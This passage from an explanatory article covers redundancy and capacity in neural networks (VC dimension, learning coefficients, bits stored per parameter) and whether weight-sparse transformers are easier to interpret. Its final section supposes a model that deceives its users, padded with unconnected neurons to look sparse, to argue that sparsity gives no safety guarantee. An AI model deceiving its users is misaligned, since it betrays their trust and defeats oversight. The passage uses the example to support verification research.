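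One objection is that the bias towards certain functions depends on how the network is written and how the weights are drawn. If the single neuron's inputs are coded as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, it can still compute the same 14 rules, because its weights and bias term can be adjusted to compensate. But with the same random parameters, the share of neurons that compute "always yes" or "always no" falls from 54 to 17 per cent. An equivalent parameterisation can therefore make a function much rarer without excluding it.

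A second objection is that gradient descent doesn't sample weights at random. In the example with two slopes, the result depended on the initial values of the factors, even though the starting function was the same. In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein compared trained networks with randomly sampled ones that fit the same small datasets. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones on new data but not the random ones, so that benefit came from gradient descent. Making them deeper hurt the performance of both kinds about equally, which suggests that the architecture was responsible.

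## Does redundancy lower a network's capacity?

Exact redundancy makes a ReLU network's capacity smaller than one would expect from its parameter count, but only by a fraction of 1 per cent. Capacity can mean the number of points a network can label arbitrarily, the number of distinguishable functions it can compute, or the amount of data it can store. Extra parameter settings that compute the same function do not increase any of these. Redundancy therefore matters mainly when someone estimates capacity by counting parameters.

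### Labelling points arbitrarily

A set of classifiers shatters a list of points if it can produce every possible assignment of "yes" and "no" to them. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest list that the set shatters. A neuron with one input x that outputs "yes" when wx + b is positive can shatter two points. It can't shatter three, because no values of w and b produce yes, no, yes from left to right, so its VC dimension is 2. If the VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, a classifier's error on new data is probably close to its error on the training data.

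Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that for ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between

c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W,

where c and C are constants. For a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, which has 78,601 parameters, their explicit upper bound is about 2.1 million points. The standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images, so the bound gives no guarantee there.

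A network's VC dimension depends only on the set of functions it can represent, so a constraint that leaves this set unchanged can't change the VC dimension, though it can tighten the upper bound on it. Rescaling can make every hidden bias −1, 0 or 1 without losing any functions, which leaves 100 fewer parameters to adjust and lowers the upper bound by about 0.1 per cent.

### Many labels in one parameter

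The lower bound comes from networks that store many labels in a single weight. One network in Bartlett and colleagues' construction has 10,000 weights that each hold 100 labels as the digits of a binary fraction. The first layer selects one of these weights, and the later layers extract the required digit. The network has 503 layers and 13,202 parameters, and it shatters a million points, or about 76 per parameter.

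With a suitable formula, one parameter is enough for any number of labels. Let a classifier answer "yes" when sin(ωx) is positive, and take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. To label them no, yes, no, set

ω = π(1 + 10 + 1,000) = 1,011π.

The sine's arguments are then 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Removing full turns of 2π leaves 1.1π, 0.11π and 1.011π, whose sines are negative, positive and negative. The term 10 produces the "no" for 0.1, and 1,000 produces the "no" for 0.001. The same method works for further points 0.0001, 0.00001 and so on, so the VC dimension is infinite.

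Both examples depend on very precise parameters. A network with n parameters of b bits each can compute at most 2^(bn) functions, so it can shatter at most bn points. For example, a network with 13,202 parameters of 8 bits each could shatter at most 105,616 points.

Theorems that rely on the parameter count therefore need some limit on the parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy data closely requires either many parameters or a steep function. For n examples with d input dimensions and a model with p parameters, the function's Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of

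√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in a certain way, as points on a high-dimensional sphere are.

In the simplest case, where the labels are random, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant K fits all of them with probability at most about e^(−nd/K²). The probability that at least one of N such functions fits is at most N times this bound, so a fit is unlikely unless K is at least about √(nd/log N). If the parameters are bounded, and small changes to them change the function only moderately, a finite grid of parameter settings can approximate the whole model. If N is the number of settings in this grid, log N is about p, up to logarithmic factors.

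Without a limit on the parameters, the grid can be far too large for this argument. A single unbounded parameter could index a list of functions that approximates every function with a given Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke proved that three-layer networks with unbounded parameters and a specially built activation function can violate the law. Their theorem also covers sparse models. If at most s parameters are nonzero, a multiple of s·log p replaces p, so a very sparse network needs a steeper function to fit the same noise.

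### Counting distinguishable functions

A function set is usually infinite, but many of its functions are nearly identical. The covering number at tolerance ε is the smallest number of functions that can be chosen from the set so that every function in the set is within ε of a chosen one at all inputs.

Consider y = abx, with a, b and x all between −1 and 1, and a tolerance of 0.01. The slope ab lies between −1 and 1, so 100 evenly spaced slopes are enough to cover the set of functions. Ignoring the redundancy and rounding a and b separately, each to within 0.005, would take 200 values for each weight, or 40,000 pairs. The covering number is still 100, so 40,000 is only a loose upper bound on it.

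*Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) uses the reordering symmetry to tighten a bound on the covering number. Sorting each hidden layer's neurons by bias loses no functions but shrinks the parameter space by a factor of d₁!·d₂!·…·d_L!, where the d's are the widths of the hidden layers. The bound falls by the same factor, which for one hidden layer of 128 neurons is 128!, or about 10²¹⁵.

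The reduction is small compared with the bound itself. Suppose this network has 784 inputs and one output, every weight and bias is between -1 and 1, and inputs have length at most 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is about 2^2,360,000, and dividing it by 128! lowers the exponent by only 716. Shen acknowledges that the improved bounds still grow with the number of parameters and can be too weak to guarantee anything for very large networks.

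If each of the 79,510 parameters in the 784-100-10 ReLU network carries ten bits, describing them all takes 795,100 bits. Ignoring the order of the hidden neurons saves log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. Rescaling makes 100 parameters unnecessary, which saves another 1,000 bits. Together, these savings are about 0.2 per cent of the total. Without an activation function, the same network would have 71,660 redundant dimensions, and its parameter count would overstate its capacity about tenfold.

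### How singular learning theory counts parameters

VC dimension and covering numbers describe everything a network could compute. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, instead measures the complexity of a particular solution. It asks how quickly the volume of nearby settings with almost the same loss shrinks as the tolerance ε gets smaller. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, write this volume as approximately

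V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a regular model, where every parameter matters and no two settings give the same function, λ is half the number of parameters. The effective parameter count is therefore 2λ.

The model y = ax₁ + bx₂ is regular. If the true function is zero and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, the mean squared error is a² + b². The settings with an error below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. For y = abx with a true slope of zero, the error is a²b². The settings with an error below ε form a cross along the two axes, and within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1 its area is

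4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)).

| Tolerance ε | Area for a² + b² | Area for a²b² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

Each time ε falls a hundredfold, the disc shrinks a hundredfold. The cross shrinks 5.9-fold and then 7.1-fold, and this factor slowly approaches 10, which is 100^½. So λ is ½, and the model has one effective parameter instead of two. An integral that Lau and colleagues use to define λ confirms this. The integral of (a²b²)^z over the square from 0 to 1 is

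1/(2z + 1)²,

which becomes infinite at z = −½. The position of this point gives λ = ½, and the power 2 gives the multiplicity, which produces the logarithm in the area formula.

For y = abx, the effective count of 1 equals the functional dimension, but in other models it can be lower. The model y = ab²x can also represent every slope, but at slope zero its error is a²b⁴ and the area with error below ε shrinks only as ε^¼, so λ is ¼ and the effective count is ½. λ can therefore differ between two parameterisations of the same function set. Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse, such as rescaling ReLU neurons. Their result does not cover replacing b by b², because that change is not invertible at zero.

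Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that n observations can be encoded with about λ·log₂ n more bits than a code based on the true distribution would use, ignoring smaller terms. For a million observations, this leading term is about 20 bits for the regular model, 10 for y = abx at slope zero and 5 for y = ab²x. A simple solution therefore needs few extra bits, even in a network that could represent much more complicated functions.

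### Estimates for trained networks

Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds at degenerate solutions, where an earlier formula can be far off. For other networks, researchers estimate λ by taking small, partly random steps around the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises:

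estimate of λ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network).

The number nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low losses. If the loss is quadratic, each direction in which it curves adds 1/(2nβ) to the average loss and therefore ½ to the estimate.

Lau and colleagues tested this method on networks without activation functions, where the exact λ is known, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. In an image classifier whose true λ is unknown, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimated λ and raised accuracy on new images.

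Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimates on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved during training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels until the loss rose by 0.5. According to a heuristic derivation, the number of bits needed for each of d parameters is about

(λ/d)·log₂(1/ε).

Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ did need finer rounding. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. However, the estimated λ and the required precision both rise during training, so the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Urdshals and colleagues also removed random attention heads and retrained the models, but the resulting loss curves were too irregular to compare with λ.

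They warn that the estimates depend on the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values. The difference could be large. The formula multiplies the average rise in the loss per token by nβ, which they set to 30, so a rise of 1 gives an estimate of 30 whether the model has a million parameters or 6.9 billion. Such estimates may help rank checkpoints, but they don't give the effective number of parameters.

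Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They found that in the billion-parameter version of Pythia, the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples were no longer close to the solution they were supposed to describe. When the samples were held close enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected that restriction rather than the model.

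Ji and colleagues also show what the estimate measures if the loss is quadratic. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½·s·μ/(1 + s·μ),

where the sampling settings determine s. With sμ equal to 9, 1 and 0.01, the contributions are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.005. The estimate is then a count of the directions that curve strongly enough for the chosen s, which needs no singular learning theory. A rival method, from *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), estimates the local volume itself and needs far fewer samples.

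### Bits stored per parameter

Storage capacity is easier to measure, because a network can be trained on random data, which contain a known amount of information and no patterns to learn. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small GPT-style models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits. If a sequence can be encoded in 100 bits using a trained model's predictions, the model has stored the other 604.

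As the dataset grew, the amount of information the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest model in the comparison, with 6.86 million parameters, stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. These figures are lower bounds, because the models might store more with better training.

Other set-ups give different numbers:

| Source | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
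|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random sequences | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) | invented facts | about 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) | random sequences | at least 2.00 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) | random labels | 0.78 |

The third row concerns an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen language model, here Qwen2.5-1.5B. With some smaller models, the measured storage for the largest dataset was zero, although training had clearly changed the predictions. The measure counted only sequences that the model could encode in fewer than 704 bits, and no sequence met that threshold after 16,000 training steps. The bits stored per parameter therefore depend on the data, training time and measurement method as well as the architecture.

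A network's storage capacity falls less than one might expect when its weights have lower precision. Morris and colleagues measured an average of 3.83 bits per parameter with 32-bit numbers and 3.51 with 16-bit numbers, a drop of only 8 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after rounding to 8 bits. Most of the bits in a 16-bit weight evidently store no training data. Exact symmetries explain little of this, since in GPT-2 small the symmetries within attention heads account for only about 1 per cent of the dimensions of the parameter space.

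Lowering the precision of the weights far enough must reduce a network's capacity. A ternary weight has three possible values, so it can hold at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, which is less than half the capacity per weight that Morris and colleagues measured.

Direct measurements of how pruning changes stored bits seem to be lacking, but counting again gives a limit. A pruned network can store information in the values of its remaining weights and in the positions of its zeros. If a share q of the weights remains, with b bits each, the maximum per original weight is

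q·b + q·log₂(1/q) + (1 − q)·log₂(1/(1 − q)).

For 16-bit weights, this limit is 5.7 bits per parameter at 70 per cent sparsity, above the 3.5 bits that dense models stored. At 90 per cent sparsity it falls to 2.1 bits, so a network filled to 3.5 bits per parameter would have to lose at least two-fifths of its data, even with perfect retraining. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B-Base had already lost much of its factual knowledge at 70 per cent sparsity.

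## Do weight constraints make networks easier to interpret?

Forcing most weights to zero makes small language models easier to interpret. The part of such a sparse model that performs a simple task has about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding part of an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, and an interpretable model can still behave badly.

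### Features of the function or of the weights

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine a network's weights and activations (the values its neurons take for a given input) to work out how it computes its outputs. Redundancy makes this harder because many weight settings compute the same function with different activations. A pattern in the activations may therefore depend on which setting training happened to reach.

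Take the network

f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)

and the inputs A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). The two neurons' activations are the same pairs of numbers. C's activations lie at 45 degrees to those of both A and B, so the network seems to treat C as equally similar to each. Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The activations for A become (10, 0) and those for C become (10, 1). C is now 6 degrees from A and 84 degrees from B, although the function hasn't changed.

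*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) works out how much the internal geometry of a network with one hidden layer can change while its function stays the same. The paper describes this geometry with a table of inner products between the activations for every pair of inputs, similar to the tables neuroscientists use to compare networks with brains. The symmetries it studies change the table in only three ways: by rescaling neurons, by duplicating neurons and dividing their outgoing weights among the copies, and by adding neurons that have no net effect on the output.

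Duplicating and adding neurons requires spare width, so a wider network can produce more tables while computing the same function. Suppose a researcher shows a ReLU network ten typical images of 784 pixels and correlates its table with one from brain recordings. If the network has 44 more neurons than the function needs, its weights can be set to bring the correlation as close to 1 or −1 as desired without changing the function. A high correlation therefore doesn't show on its own that the network and the brain compute similar things. The theorem proves that such weight settings exist, but not that training finds them.

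Choosing the setting with the smallest sum of squared parameters can remove the ambiguity among equivalent settings. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, all equivalent settings with the smallest sum give the same table, whatever the network's width. In the example, the sum is 4 for the original weights and about 102 after rescaling, so this rule selects the original. Every function the network can represent has a setting with the smallest sum, so the rule excludes no functions.

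### Descriptions that ignore redundant directions

Another approach is to leave the weights unconstrained and look for a description of the network that doesn't depend on the redundancy. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) proposes this for redundancy on the training data rather than on all inputs. It identifies three sources: linear relations among a layer's activations, linear relations among the gradients that reach a layer, and ReLU neurons that are active on the same inputs.

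For example, suppose that h₃ = h₁ + h₂ for every training input, where the h's are activations in one layer. A neuron in the next layer that computes

2h₁ + 3h₂ + 4h₃

could then compute 6h₁ + 7h₂ instead, which removes a connection without changing any output on the training data. They argued that removing redundancy in this way leaves fewer interactions to explain, and conjectured that the result would be easier to interpret.

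A companion paper by Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested the idea with a method that changes the coordinates of each layer's activations. The method drops directions in which the activations hardly vary or that hardly affect the next layer, and lines up the rest with their strongest effects on that layer. In small image classifiers, it found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas principal component analysis, a standard method, spread this distinction over several. Using the true labels to correct the value along that direction raised one classifier's accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent.

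In GPT-2 small, however, the new directions were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, and the interactions between them remained fairly dense. The researchers concluded that the method in that form did not suit large language models. The method assumes that a layer represents no more features than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more features by giving them overlapping directions.

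Some of the same researchers have since split up the weights themselves. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. They train the pieces so that only a few matter for any given input, meaning that removing any combination of the others barely changes the output. In a language model with 67 million parameters, they found that pieces of the attention layers often had a clear role but spanned several heads. They also used the pieces to edit by hand how a model predicts emotions.

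Such pieces work well despite the redundancy in attention. Replacing a head's value matrix V with VB and its output matrix O with B⁻¹O leaves the head's output unchanged. Multiplying the pieces of V by B and those of O by B⁻¹ gives matching pieces of the new matrices, and removing one of these has exactly the same effect on the output as removing the original piece.

### Training with mostly zero weights

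A third approach constrains the weights during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The models started dense, and the number of nonzero weights usually fell steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. The researchers also set about three-quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network.

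The model is trained with the constraint in place, instead of being pruned afterwards. A weight at zero still receives gradients, so it can become nonzero again if that would be useful.

They measured how readable the models were using 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do the task alone. The search learns an on-off switch for each node, which is a single neuron, an attention channel, or an entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. It balances errors on the task against the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average value over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights that connect its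 nodes.

They then compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on the training text. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at every level of task performance they tried. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, which is evidence that the model relied on the circuit's nodes.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and the sign of another neuron's activation shows whether the mark is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

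Another circuit determines whether the model closes one or two square brackets. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a high average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

### The price of sparsity

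When a model's total size stays fixed, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Zeroing 999 weights in 1,000 leaves far too few free parameters to represent every function that a dense model of that size can.

Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved predictions and made circuits smaller. The wider model can still represent what the narrower one could, and it has more possible positions for its nonzero weights. The choice of positions can carry up to 4.7 bits of information per nonzero weight if one weight in 10 is nonzero, and up to 11.4 bits if one in 1,000 is.

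Gao and colleagues estimate that these wider, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion such operations per second, but only about 60 trillion on the circuits that handle scattered weights. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

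Since sparse models are unlikely to match the best dense ones, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to study existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other before every attention layer and MLP. They trained hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, to reproduce the dense model's outputs.

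They then took text with an opening double quotation mark and changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark to "single". When they translated this change into the dense model, the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the sparse model's channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but the evidence comes from two tasks and small, four-layer models.

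### Do the circuits show what the model does?

A small circuit that performs a task may still work differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of them, and a less consistent advantage on the third. But the search could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that, with above 95 per cent accuracy, followed a male name with "is" and a female name with "when", where the sensible words were "he" and "she". The circuit for the sensible task needed about 10 nodes.

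In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. The two people in the examples used for the search always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun from the second name alone. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they relied on this shortcut, which the full model didn't use.

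Drori attributes the problem to the circuit search rather than to sparse training. Drori's version set disabled nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. A search over thousands of nodes can also find deletions whose errors happen to cancel. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* guards against this by testing its pieces against the most damaging combinations of deletions its method can find.

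In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights in the MLPs rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if it reliably accounted for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect on new text and applied to no more than half of all positions.

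| Model | Weights set to zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | about 99% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | none | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | none | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps with interpretation, but even in the best model 85 per cent of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule for when they matter. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may arise because few single weights in the dense models had a large effect on the loss, which leaves less for a rule to explain. The rules also don't describe what a weight contributes.

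### A readable model is not a guaranteed one

Sparsity rules out many equivalent descriptions of a network. In an attention head, for example, most changes to the query and key matrices that preserve their product would make some of the zero weights nonzero. Reordering neurons or heads preserves sparsity, but it only changes how the neurons or heads are labeled.

Training a sparse model doesn't produce a more readable version of a particular dense model, because two models with the same average loss can compute different functions. An explanation of the sparse model therefore applies to the dense one only as far as tests such as the bridge experiments support it.

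A constraint on the weights guarantees safe behaviour only if a proof connects the constraint to a relevant property of the function. Non-negative weights in a ReLU network guarantee that the output never falls when an input rises, and limiting every layer's spectral norm limits how fast the output can change. No such proof connects sparsity with honesty or with refusing dangerous requests. If the model can be made larger, sparsity alone can't exclude any behaviour of a dense model. For example, adding enough unconnected neurons to a model that deceives its users makes 99.9 per cent of its weights zero without changing its outputs.

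Researchers can still use a readable circuit to find a specific weakness, as they did with long lists. But a safety guarantee based on such an explanation would also require checking that the explanation is faithful to the model, as Gao and colleagues point out. One strict check is to replace each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other text, and see whether the model still does the task. Gao and colleagues used average values instead, and found in early tests that the strict check was much harder to pass.
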